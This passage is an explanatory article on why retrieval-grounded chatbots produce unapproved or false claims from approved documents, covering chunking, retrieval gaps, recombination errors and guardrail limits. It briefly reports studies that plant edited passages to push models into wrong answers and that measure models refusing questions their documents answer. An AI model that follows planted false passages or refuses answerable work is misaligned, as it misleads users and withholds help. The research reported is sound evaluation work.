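# Why chatbots that answer from approved documents still say things nobody approved, and what guardrails can guarantee

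## How a retrieval-grounded chatbot produces an answer, and what approval covers

A retrieval-grounded chatbot searches a fixed collection of documents for text relevant to a question, then gives that text to a language model, which writes the reply. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Organisations use such chatbots to explain their own rules, products and services, as the British government does with GOV.UK Chat. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report by Hagen, Mothe and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, describes the purpose of RAG as tying a model's statements to relevant documents to combat hallucination. In many organisations, a responsible person has read and approved every document in the collection, but nobody has read the reply, because the model writes it only after a customer asks.

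The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Language models already stored much factual knowledge in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. But developers could not easily correct or extend that knowledge or trace an answer to its origin, and the models sometimes produced fluent statements with no factual basis. Lewis and colleagues added a second memory that people could read and edit, a searchable copy of Wikipedia. To test the effect of changing that copy, they asked the system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly with the 2018 copy and 4% with the 2016 copy, without any retraining in between. This is useful to an organisation whose rules change every year, because somebody can edit the document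 and the answers will mostly change to match.

### From document to prompt

Suppose an insurer has approved three passages:

- **P1:** "Standard plan customers may cancel within 30 days of purchase for a full refund."
- **P2:** "Premium plan customers may cancel at any time."
- **P3:** "Refunds are not paid once a claim has been made."

A Premium customer asks whether they will get any money back if they cancel. The chatbot answers, "Premium customers may cancel at any time for a full refund." None of the three passages contains that claim.

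Long before the question arrived, the insurer's software split the documents into passages short enough to search and to fit into a prompt. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. An embedding model then turned each of the insurer's passages into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with related meanings tend to get similar vectors. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes this as an offline step that produces a searchable index.

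When the question comes in, an embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the search returns the passages with the closest vectors, usually a handful (five or ten in the 2020 system). Closeness measures shared subject matter. P1 is about refunds and cancellation, so it ranks high for a question about refunds on cancellation, even though it applies to a plan this customer does not have.

The software then pastes the passages, the question and some standing instructions into a single prompt. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) lists as an advantage of RAG that developers don't have to modify the model, because only its input changes. But the approved text reaches the model in the same form as everything else in the prompt, and the model has no separate channel for binding rules.

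Many current systems are more elaborate. The pipelines that Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* could also rewrite the question, re-rank the search results, compress the passages and run a verification loop around the answer. In the "agentic" systems that Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) survey in *SoK*, the model itself determines when to search, what to search for and whether to search again. These additions can change which passages end up in the prompt, and some add a check at the end, but a language model still writes the answer. Better retrieval does not ensure that the answer is faithful to the retrieved passages. Levy and colleagues measured retrieval and faithfulness separately and found that the components that improve one differ from those that improve the other, and that tuning a pipeline for one can harm the other.

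### One word at a time

The model writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(yᵢ | x, z, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the question, z is the set of retrieved passages, y₁ to yᵢ₋₁ are the words already written, and yᵢ is the next word. The system picks a word from this distribution, appends it, and repeats the calculation with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the words picked at each step.

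The passages sit to the right of the bar, among the conditions. They raise the probability of some words and lower that of others, often by a lot. They do not remove any word from the list. The reason is in the last step of the calculation, which *Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2025) writes out for the usual design: the model gives every token v a score s(v), and a function with the name softmax converts the scores into probabilities,

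P(v) = exp(s(v)/τ) / Σ exp(s(w)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ, the temperature, sets how strongly the system favours high scores. An exponential is always greater than zero, so every token keeps some probability. *Grounded Decoding* (2026), which proposes a way of pulling answers closer to the passages, makes the point neatly: it computes a distribution from the retrieved documents alone, without the question, and even this one covers the full vocabulary. (Many systems discard the least likely words before choosing, but they discard by probability and do not look at whether a word occurs in the passages.)

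Banning words from outside the passages would not have prevented the insurer's chatbot from giving this answer, because every word of "Premium customers may cancel at any time for a full refund" occurs in P1 or P2. The model could have ended the sentence after "at any time", as P2 does. But "for" may well have scored higher than a full stop, because the question was about money and "for a full refund" closely follows "cancel" in P1.

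To measure how much the passages contribute to an answer, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, divided the probability of each written token among seven sources in five open models. Four are the question, the passages, the earlier words of the answer and the current token. The other three are inside the model, and one of them is the feed-forward layers, where researchers locate much of the knowledge stored in training. The seven shares add up exactly to the token's probability, but the individual shares are better read as estimates because the split between question, passages and earlier words depends on a rule that Lu and colleagues chose. They found that a small contribution from the passages to an answer's nouns was one sign of hallucination.

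The model can also answer from stored knowledge alone. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues gave the correct answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained it. A system that can only copy spans of text would have scored zero, and Lewis and colleagues count this difference as a strength in their 2020 paper. For an insurer that wants only approved content, the same ability causes the trouble. In another of their examples, the model combined stored knowledge with retrieved text. Given "Hemingway" and five documents, it wrote a quiz clue that named two novels, using one document for *A Farewell to Arms* and another for *The Sun Also Rises*. Once it had written the first token of each title, it no longer depended on any particular document and could finish the title from memory. The clue was correct, but the model produced it in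 much the same way as the insurer's false sentence was produced.

The standing instructions matter as well. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, edited one assertion in a passage so that it supported a wrong answer, and put the matching question to systems that had answered it correctly without any documents. With an instruction to treat the documents as the primary source even if they seemed mistaken, GPT-5.6 gave the planted wrong answer to about 20% of such trivia questions. With an instruction that let it prefer its own knowledge, the figure was about 8%. The passages were identical in both conditions. (The remaining 80% are not all cases of a model ignoring its documents, since the other passages stayed in the prompt unedited and may have supported the right answer.)

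### Approved, grounded, true and novel

Approving a chatbot's source documents does not approve its answers, and even an approved answer can be false. Four properties are easy to confuse here and need to be kept separate.

An **approved** text is one that the responsible people have reviewed and released for use. Approval applies to a fixed wording. For example, under the UK code on medicines advertising, a company must not issue promotional material until a nominated signatory has certified its final form, with no later amendments, according to guidance from the PMCPA, which administers the code. The insurer's reviewers approved P1, P2 and P3 only as they are worded in their documents.

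A claim is **grounded** if the retrieved passages support it. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) offer a practical test in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A statement passes if an ordinary hearer would agree with it once "According to P" is put in front, where P is the source text. "According to P2, Premium customers may cancel at any time" passes, but adding "for a full refund" makes it fail, whether P is any one of the three passages or all three together. Content that the retrieved passages do not support is a hallucination, even if it is correct.

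A claim is **true** if it matches the facts, which for a refund rule are what the insurer owes its customers. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of their test and treat source quality as a separate matter.

A claim is **novel** if no source document makes it, whether or not the claim is true. Novelty depends on the whole collection, while groundedness depends only on the few passages that the search returned.

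The combinations come apart in practice. The table assumes that the documents match the insurer's real rules, except where it notes otherwise.

| Statement in the answer | Wording approved? | Grounded? | True? | Novel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Premium plan customers may cancel at any time" (P2, word for word) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "With Premium you can cancel whenever you like" (paraphrase of P2) | No | Yes | Yes | No: new wording, same claim |
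| "You bought Standard ten days ago and have made no claim, so you can still get a full refund" (inference from P1 and P3) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| P1, word for word, after the insurer has cut the period to 14 days and forgotten to update the document | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "You can cancel by phone" (correct, but in no document) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Your cover ends at midnight" (word for word in an approved document that the search did not return) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
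| "Premium customers may cancel at any time for a full refund" | No | No | No | Yes |

The last row is a recombination error, a false or misleading novel statement made by joining, reordering or trimming passages that are each correct. "Premium customers may cancel at any time" comes from P2 and "for a full refund" from P1, so a reviewer who checked the two fragments against the documents would find both. The joined sentence attaches the Standard plan's refund to the Premium plan and drops its 30-day limit. It is false because P3 denies a refund to anyone who has made a claim, and the sentence has no such exception. The three passages leave open whether a Premium customer without a claim gets any money back. Trimming alone can cause a similar error, as in "Standard plan customers may cancel for a full refund", which is P1 without its time limit.

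But a novel claim is not necessarily a bad one. Rashkin and colleagues describe a system that works out that George Harrison was 25 when his first solo album came out, from a source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date. In another example, a source gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the system adds them to get 558 minutes for the trilogy. Neither source contains the result, but few readers would object to it, and a chatbot that refused all such inferences would be tiresome to use. In early 2025, Aaron Tay gave Google's NotebookLM a source stating that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1 January 1959, and asked whether he was born after 2 January 1959 (*When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, 2025). NotebookLM, which had kept to its sources better than its rivals in Tay's other trials, failed to conclude that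 he was not. The products have changed since then, but their designers still have to choose which inferences to allow, and the type of reasoning can't settle that choice, because the same reasoning produces both the ten-day refund in the table and the insurer's false promise from passages with different content.

### Why nobody can approve the answers in advance

An organisation might try to close the gap by reviewing the answers too, before the chatbot opens to the public. Take a modest collection of 1,000 passages and a search that returns five. The number of different sets of five is

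1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996 / (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 8,250,291,250,200,

or about 8.25 trillion. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need some 261,000 years. This counts only what might go into the prompt. Each set can meet any number of differently worded questions, and for each of those the model can word its answer in many ways.

The figure overstates the practical problem because most of the 8.25 trillion sets will never come up. A search returns passages on related subjects. But the sets that do come up depend on what customers type, which the insurer does not know beforehand. Reviewing the thousand most common questions is feasible and probably worth doing, but it leaves all other questions unreviewed.

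US financial regulation has run into the same difficulty. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, requires a principal of the firm (a senior supervisor) to approve each retail communication under its Rule 2210, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Standard chatbot replies that reach more than 25 retail investors within 30 days probably count as such communications, according to Bloomberg Tax's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026), FINRA proposed replacing approval before use with risk-based supervision, partly because of advances in generative AI. Under that system, a firm would have to show that it controls what its chatbot tells people, without having read each sentence first.

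Much of that control comes from guardrails, which are separate checks or restrictions, outside the writing model, that block, edit or limit what reaches the user. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) lists the common kinds: banned phrases, classifiers that recognise unwanted content, a second model that judges the first one's output, and, where a model can take actions, a monitor that can stop them. An instruction in the prompt to "answer only from the documents" is not a guardrail, because it is more input to the model and only shifts the probabilities of what it writes.

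Guardrails both miss answers they should stop and block answers they should allow, as Amer and colleagues point out. If the insurer bans the phrase "full refund", it blocks the correct answer to every Standard customer who asks about P1. If it bans the phrase only in answers about Premium, the model can still write "you will get all your money back". A groundedness checker, a guardrail that scores whether the passages support an answer, has a harder task than either ban, because it must detect when no approved passage supports a sentence, even if every word in the sentence is approved.

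## How splitting and selecting documents leaves out conditions

Some answers are bound to be wrong because the prompt lacks a condition on which the rule depends. Suppose one of the insurer's Standard customers bought the plan ten days ago and has since made a claim. The customer asks whether cancelling will bring a full refund but does not mention the claim. The search returns P1 (the Standard refund) and P2 (Premium cancellation) but misses P3 (no refund after a claim), because P3 is in a chapter on claims and mentions neither cancelling nor the plans. A careful writer who saw only P1 and P2 would quote P1 and have no reason to ask about claims. That answer uses approved wording and is fully supported by the retrieved passages, but this customer will not get a refund.

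The Premium customer in the original example would get only a slightly better answer. A careful writer would notice that neither P1 nor P2 gives a refund rule for Premium and would say so instead of combining them, but the reply would still leave out the exclusion.

### Where errors begin

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) traces wrong answers to the stage that caused them. The system it studied split the documents, searched them, re-ranked the results using a second model that passed on only the best, and then wrote an answer. It answered 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine, and an automatic check marked 27% of the answers as wrong. The researchers examined 406 of these by hand, confirmed 377 as errors, and assigned each to the earliest stage that had gone wrong. Splitting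 accounted for 77, search for 161, re-ranking for 46 and writing for 93, so three-quarters of the errors began before the model started writing.

That share comes from one system, which Leung and colleagues had deliberately not tuned to its documents. Counting only the earliest fault also raises the share for the early stages, because it leaves out the model's mistake in answering from poor passages. The share also depends on the documents. In a second dataset, where people had prepared self-contained paragraphs by hand, the classification found no splitting errors.

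In one of their cases, a chatbot treated missing information as evidence that something had not happened. It was asked how much a company named Green Fields had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the chatbot replied that the company had not raised any funds that month. Leung and colleagues classify this as a writing error, a failure to abstain, because the collection did not contain the answer. But a customer would get the same kind of reply if the answer existed and the search had missed it. With P3 missing from the prompt, a chatbot could tell the insurer's customer that there are no exceptions to the refund.

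### Conditions that stand somewhere else

The simplest way to split a document is to cut it after a fixed number of tokens. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025), a study of chemistry texts, warns that such cuts can separate a definition from its context, or an experiment's conditions from its outcome. They can just as easily separate a passage from its heading. If the insurer's handbook prints "You may cancel at any time" under the heading "Premium plan", a cut between the two leaves a passage that seems to apply to everyone.

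Splitting a document in the wrong place can also keep the search from finding a relevant passage. Leung and colleagues asked a chatbot why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The best passage explained that "the country" faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60% of the world's typhoons form, but the name "Philippines" was in the passage before it. The search ranked the best passage too low to return it, and the chatbot gave a vague answer about geography and climate.

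Many conditions are written apart from the rules they qualify. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a lending policy whose exceptions are in an annex. A language model went through the policy's 90 paragraphs five times, extracting the rules and matching them to the exceptions. It proposed 28 matches beyond those the paragraphs spelled out, and many of these were valid. In some, one paragraph pointed to another, which pointed to an exception. In others, the exception was relevant although the paragraph never referred to the annex. Even when splitting leaves such a paragraph whole, someone reading it gets no hint that an exception is missing.

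Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on a policy for construction projects, modelled on clauses from the London insurance market. The policy covers sound property damaged by the failure of a defective part, but not sound property that workers damage to reach that part. For projects of £100 million or more, another clause restores cover for this access damage. A further clause withdraws it if the defect is in the design, and a last one removes that exception for projects of £500 million or more. Access damage on a £600 million project with a faulty design is therefore covered. If the last clause is left out, the damage appears not to be covered, and if the last two are left out, it appears to be covered again. A prompt that omits a single clause can therefore support the opposite of what the policy provides, even if every clause it includes is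 worded correctly.

### A search that always returns something

Even a well-cut passage reaches the chatbot only if the search selects it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) compares this search with a web cache, which reports a miss when it does not hold the requested page. A similarity search has no such signal and returns the closest passages even when none of them answers the question.

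The closest passages may be about the wrong thing. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a system on 947 laws, standards and other documents about AI policy. Governments borrow each other's wording, so a question about one country sometimes brought up passages from another, and the model then attributed the foreign rule to the country in the question. P1 reaches the Premium customer in the same way. When the collection lacked a recent law, the search often returned related but outdated documents, which could lead to confident wrong answers.

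Mathur and colleagues also trained the search model on questions from the field. The first relevant passage then tended to appear nearer the top of the results, and a standard score for this rose from 0.64 to as much as 0.75. But the accuracy of the answers to 300 questions fell from 0.605 to 0.580. The writing model had only 7 billion parameters, and a larger one might have answered more accurately from the same passages.

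Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, tested the stages separately on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the government about tax and public finance. They treated the provisions cited in the experts' replies as the ones a search should find among 41,389 passages of law. They built 12 systems by combining three search methods (by meaning, by keyword, and both together) with two re-rankers and two writing models, GPT-4o and the Korean-optimised EXAONE-3.5. For 52% to 56% of the questions, depending on the search method, the first 200 results contained none of the cited provisions. Kim and Lee attribute this to citizens describing their situation in everyday words while statutes use legal terms.

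The answers were poor as well. GPT-4o, acting as judge, compared each answer with the expert's reply, and an answer counted as correct only if its conclusion and its reasoning both matched. Between 11% and 14% did, against about 10% when the models answered without any documents. Retrieval did more to reduce clear errors, which fell from 48.5% to between 41% and 43% for GPT-4o. (The judge's verdict on the remaining answers was inconclusive.)

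Kim and Lee then checked which stage's results were associated with better answers. When the cited provisions ranked higher among the final 20, GPT-4o gave fewer incorrect answers in all six of its systems, and EXAONE did so in two of its six. They also conclude that finding more of the cited provisions among the first 200 results can make answers worse, and they take this as evidence against the idea that more context is better. That conclusion looks weak, because only 4 of the 36 coefficients behind it are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about two. Every system also put 20 provisions into the prompt, so the experiment never varied how much text the model had to read.

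Kim and Lee's breakdown of causes also calls for caution. The judge attributed 71% to 73% of GPT-4o's errors to misreading the law and only 26% to 28% to faulty retrieval. Those shares are hard to reconcile with the search results, which included none of the cited provisions for half the questions. The judge's printed instructions include the question and the two answers but not the retrieved provisions, so the judge could not tell which provisions the model was missing.

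### Old and new versions together

Suppose the insurer cuts the refund period from 30 days to 14 and leaves the old leaflet in the collection. The two versions of P1 are almost identical in meaning, so a search that returns one will probably return the other. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) studied how models handle conflicting sources. They collected 458 questions with about nine web pages each, and had experts label the kind of disagreement, if any. Each kind calls for a different response. The answer should give the latest information if some of it is outdated, and present the different opinions neutrally if experts disagree.

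With an ordinary prompt, the models responded as desired in 59% to 68% of cases, although the sources supported 90% to 98% of their factual sentences. So an answer can be supported by its sources and still use the wrong version of the information. Asked how many people had been on the International Space Station, one model gave 258, from a May 2022 page, as one of two competing figures. A response that Cattan and colleagues accepted gave 279, from March 2024, and identified the earlier figure as older. Telling the models which kind of conflict the sources contained raised the share of desired responses by 24 percentage points on average. It helped less with outdated or false information, where the best model improved from 74% to 80%.

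Some of the conflicts arose only because search snippets left out context. Snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955 as the year Toyota "first" appeared, but the full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division and the launch of a car. Cattan and colleagues therefore used longer extracts from the pages instead.

### When the passages do not settle the question

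A passage can be about the right subject and still not answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A text that explains what a 404 error is and what causes it is highly relevant, but it does not name the laboratory.

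*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this distinction into a definition. Context is sufficient for a question if and only if the question has some plausible answer given the information in that context. "Plausible" means an answer of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a place. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

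Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can do it while a chatbot is running. Joren and colleagues labelled 115 pairs of question and context by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. On the 52 pairs with insufficient context, five models gave wrong answers in 15% (GPT-4o) to 40% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of cases and abstained in 50% to 73%. They answered the rest correctly from memory, inference or luck.

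A model can give more wrong answers with relevant but insufficient text than with no text at all. Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, report that the open model Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

Those models date from 2024, but later ones still have the problem. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on 300 questions about Minecraft features added after the date of the documents the models could search. A model passed if it acknowledged that it lacked the answer, which happened on average 17.1% of the time without a search and 56.4% after one search. Neither larger nor newer models did significantly better. Twenty of the 27 are open-weight models, so the strongest closed ones may differ. A common failure was to assume that something missing from the documents did not exist. For example,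 copper horse armour gives 4 points of protection, but when asked for the figure, Qwen3 32B replied that there was no such item and that it would therefore give 0.

Instructing a model to refuse when the documents lack the answer helps only partly. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. The models still answered between 40% and 99% of these questions, and some refused more than a quarter of the questions that the documents did answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested over 30 models, including the leading ones of the time. They refused correctly less than half the time on tasks with several documents.

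Sufficient context addresses only part of the insurer's problem. The Premium customer's question fails the test because P1 and P2 contain no refund rule for Premium, so a good rater could stop the answer. The Standard customer's question passes because P1 supplies a plausible answer, and nothing in the question or the passages points to P3. Joren and colleagues deliberately let a context count as sufficient even if the answer it contains is incorrect, since a rater has no correct answer to compare it with.

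### What the usual remedies leave

Better cuts and larger passages help when a condition is close to the rule. Leung and colleagues switched from fixed-length cuts to cuts between sentences and passed more passages to the model. Wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. By their automatic classification, errors from broken context fell from 207 to 78, while answers with fabricated content rose from 34 to 53. This breakdown is rough, because the classifier matched human judgments of which stage had failed in only 58% of cases. Larger passages also bring in more irrelevant text, which can weaken the match with the question and mislead the model. Another common measure is to let neighbouring passages overlap by a few lines, but none of these measures connects P1 to a sentence in the claims chapter.

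Storing the heading with each passage takes little extra work and addresses a different failure. The splitting method in *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) repeats a parent heading in every passage under it and never divides a numbered procedure. "You may cancel at any time" would then keep its heading, "Premium plan". *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) describes a related method, late chunking, in which the embedding model reads a long stretch of text before the software divides it, so that each passage's vector reflects the surrounding text. This could help a search find the typhoon passage, but it changes only the vector, so the writing model would still read "the country". A heading can show the model whom a rule applies to, but it rarely lists the exceptions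 printed elsewhere.

A date filter can remove the superseded leaflet if someone has recorded the dates correctly, but it can't supply a new rule that nobody has added to the collection. The newest version also isn't always the right one, because a customer who bought the plan under the 30-day terms may still be entitled to them. In that case, the filter needs the purchase date as well as the document's date.

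Re-ranking moves good passages nearer the top of the search results. In Kim and Lee's combined search, it raised the share of cited provisions among the first 20 results from 17% to 29%. But it can't promote a passage that the search did not return, and it sometimes discards one that the search did return. In a case from Leung and colleagues, the question was which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The search found both sentences, but the re-ranker dropped the passage with the eight-year sentence, and the chatbot named the defendant sentenced to four years. When Thakur and colleagues added re-ranking and automatic rewording of the question to their search, all 12 models they tested also became less likely to abstain when they lacked the answer.

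Searching again has a similar drawback. When Thakur and colleagues let models ask for up to two more rounds of search, correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions hardly moved (68.5% to 69.3%). *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) reports better results for a Google product in which a separate agent lists what is missing and has the system search again for it. The product answered 90.1% of the questions in a public test correctly, even though it had to pick the right one of four document collections. That test measures how well a system finds answers that exist, not whether it reports that information is missing. In Google's own example, a doctor asks about a patient's medication, diet and allergies, and the agent can tell that the allergy information is missing because the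 doctor asked for it. Nobody asked the insurer's chatbot about P3, so an agent like this might not notice that P3 was missing.

The same limit applies to checks that run before the model writes. Chen and colleagues built a small check that reads only the question and the passages. When it compared a sufficient set of passages with an insufficient one, it scored the sufficient set higher 84% of the time, against 78% for a leading model asked directly and 50% for guessing. It could well flag the Premium question, but nothing in the Standard question or its passages shows that anything is missing.

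An insurer with a short policy could skip splitting and searching and put the whole document into every prompt. This is the most direct fix for a missing condition in a small collection, because P3 would always be in the prompt, but the model still has to notice it. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) advises against full-length documents because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input, though that advice rests on experiments with older models. In *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026), a model turned health-insurance policies into computer rules. In 73.5% of the failures, the model had not worked the correct attribute into the rule, often because the list was long and the item came late. A long prompt also includes outdated text unless somebody removes it, and the model must still apply the exceptions in the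 right order.

The remedy that fits P3 best is to record which exceptions belong to which rules, so that whenever the search returns P1, the software adds P3. *CA-RAG* (2026) tries something close to this for texts about data sharing. Ordinary retrieval often found the general policy on sharing data with third parties but left out the safeguards attached to it, such as standard contract clauses. Retrieval that followed the dependencies between provisions left out these safeguards less often. The hard part for the insurer is listing the links between rules and exceptions. A language model can suggest links, as in the lending study, but some of its suggestions there were invalid, so someone who knows the policy has to check them, and do so again whenever a document changes.

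## How the model joins passages into a claim no source makes

A model can combine passages wrongly even when the prompt contains every relevant one. Suppose the search returns P1 (the Standard refund), P2 (Premium cancellation) and P3 (no refund after a claim), and the Premium customer asks about getting money back. A correct answer would say that Premium customers may cancel at any time, that nobody gets a refund after a claim, and that the passages give no refund rule for Premium. The chatbot can instead promise a full refund. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that sets of statements that are each true can lead language models to false conclusions.

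### Six ways to combine passages wrongly

The table gives an example of each kind of false combination. Like P1 and P2, the other passages in it are invented and come from the same insurer.

| Kind | Two passages | Joined claim | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two entities merged into one | "Harbour Garage in Leeds replaces windscreens free of charge." "Harbour Garage in York opens on Sundays." | "Harbour Garage replaces windscreens free of charge and opens on Sundays." | These are two garages, and neither passage gives both facts about either one. |
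| A benefit moved from one case to another | P1 and P2 | "Premium customers may cancel at any time for a full refund." | The refund belongs to the Standard plan. |
| An invented cause or sequence | "Premiums rose by 6% in April." "Our new garage contracts began in April." | "Premiums rose because of the new garage contracts." | The passages share a month and give no cause. |
| A general rule drawn from particular cases | "We settle windscreen claims within five days." "We settle theft claims within five days." | "We settle all claims within five days." | Injury claims may take months. |
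| Figures combined wrongly | "Customers who pay annually get 20% off." "Customers who renew online get 10% off." | "Pay annually and renew online to get 30% off." | Neither passage lets customers combine the discounts. |
| A gap filled from training | "You can cancel by email." "We pay refunds to the card you used." | "Cancel by email and the money will be on your card within ten working days." | The ten days come from neither passage. |

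In the first five rows, the model adds only a connection between things the passages contain, but in the last row it adds a fact. The discount claim would probably be wrong even if the insurer let customers combine the two offers, because taking 10% off a price already cut by 20% leaves 72% of the original price, a discount of 28%.

Researchers have several names for these errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses "conflation of facts" for merging separate pieces of information into a distorted picture, and "overclaim" for a claim that is not universally valid. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "amalgamated hallucinations" for cases where a model wrongly merges several facts or conditions from one prompt.

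Other schemes classify an error by its relation to the source, not by its cause. According to the survey *Mycelium* (2026), RAGTruth, a collection of chatbot answers with errors marked by hand, separates content that conflicts with the source from content that has no basis in it. The insurer's false sentence belongs to one category or the other, depending on whether the customer has made a claim. An organisation that counted its chatbot's errors this way would not learn how many came from joining passages.

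### Matching each benefit to its owner

To answer from several passages, a model has to keep track of which fact belongs to which plan, which researchers call binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied binding with lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", followed by the question "Who loves pie?" Earlier research on lists of two or three pairs had found that models find the answer by position: "pie" is in the second clause, so the answer is the person in the second clause. To test this on longer lists, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a model on two different lists and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. They had designed the lists so that each possible mechanism would then produce a different answer, and they recorded which answer the model gave.

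With 20 groups in the list, position determined the answer for groups at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the other answers came from nearby clauses. Two other mechanisms made up for the imprecise position signal. One uses the word in the question to look up its partner, and the other points directly to the answer. The same mixture of all three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

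This could explain why a chatbot that reads a long comparison of plans might credit one plan with its neighbour's benefit. But the experiment deliberately set the mechanisms against each other, so it does not measure how often models mix things up when nobody interferes. It also fits the insurer's case poorly, because the insurer has only two plans and no passage contains a refund rule for Premium, whereas every list in the experiment contained the right answer. Even a model that never confused the two plans would have to say that the rule is missing or get one from somewhere else.

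### The passages against stored knowledge

When a passage lacks a rule, the model can take one from another passage or from its training. The feed-forward layers supply much of the stored knowledge, while attention heads bring information from earlier tokens, including the passages, to the token the model is about to write.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied Llama-2-7B, a small open model, using answers from RAGTruth. They scored each attention head's use of the passages by comparing the token the model was writing with the passage tokens to which that head gave most weight. They also measured how much each feed-forward layer changed the model's prediction of the next word. Of the 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 scored higher for use of the passages in accurate answers than in hallucinated ones. The later feed-forward layers changed the prediction more when the answer was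 hallucinated.

The heads most closely linked to hallucination tended to be copying heads, which carry a token's content forward largely unchanged. Sun and colleagues added noise to the copying heads and amplified the feed-forward layers linked to hallucination. Each change hurt the model's predictions of accurate answers more than the same change to other heads or layers did, which is evidence that the link is causal. The researchers also found that the heads usually attended to the right text, and that the model more often failed by losing the information later, while it was writing.

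*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) disputes the idea that these errors come simply from the model's stored knowledge. The study examined long reports that two newer Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. It compared a model's internal activity when it cited a document that supported its sentence with its activity when it cited one that did not. Correct citations went with stronger activity in the feed-forward layers, the opposite of what the ReDeEP account would suggest. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as the model's stored knowledge confirming what it has read, and they attribute wrong citations to poor coordination between reading and recall.

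The pattern also changed with model size. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of information pointed in the same direction when a citation was correct, while in the 8-billion-parameter model they contributed different things. The evidence is fairly thin, resting on 200 wrong citations, most of them labelled by another language model. Choosing a document number is also a different task from stating a refund rule. The study narrows the earlier finding more than it refutes it, but it suggests that a warning sign in one model may not carry over to another.

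Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, tried to switch models between copying from the prompt and answering from memory. They gave three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters false statements, for example that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. The models copied the falsehood and almost never gave the correct answer. The researchers then pushed a model towards its memory by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to its internal state at the false word. With this push, one of the models answered 66% of the questions in one set correctly from memory. A push a tenth as strong in the other direction could make a model copy a name from a vague sentence that had no bearing on the question, and it worked at several places in the prompt.

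A model that copies from the passages can still copy the wrong thing, so one that relied on them more heavily could just as easily have written the insurer's false sentence. Conflict between the passages and the model's stored knowledge explains the invented ten working days better than it explains the misplaced refund.

### Why models guess

A model that finds no refund rule for Premium could report that. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and testing both push models to guess instead.

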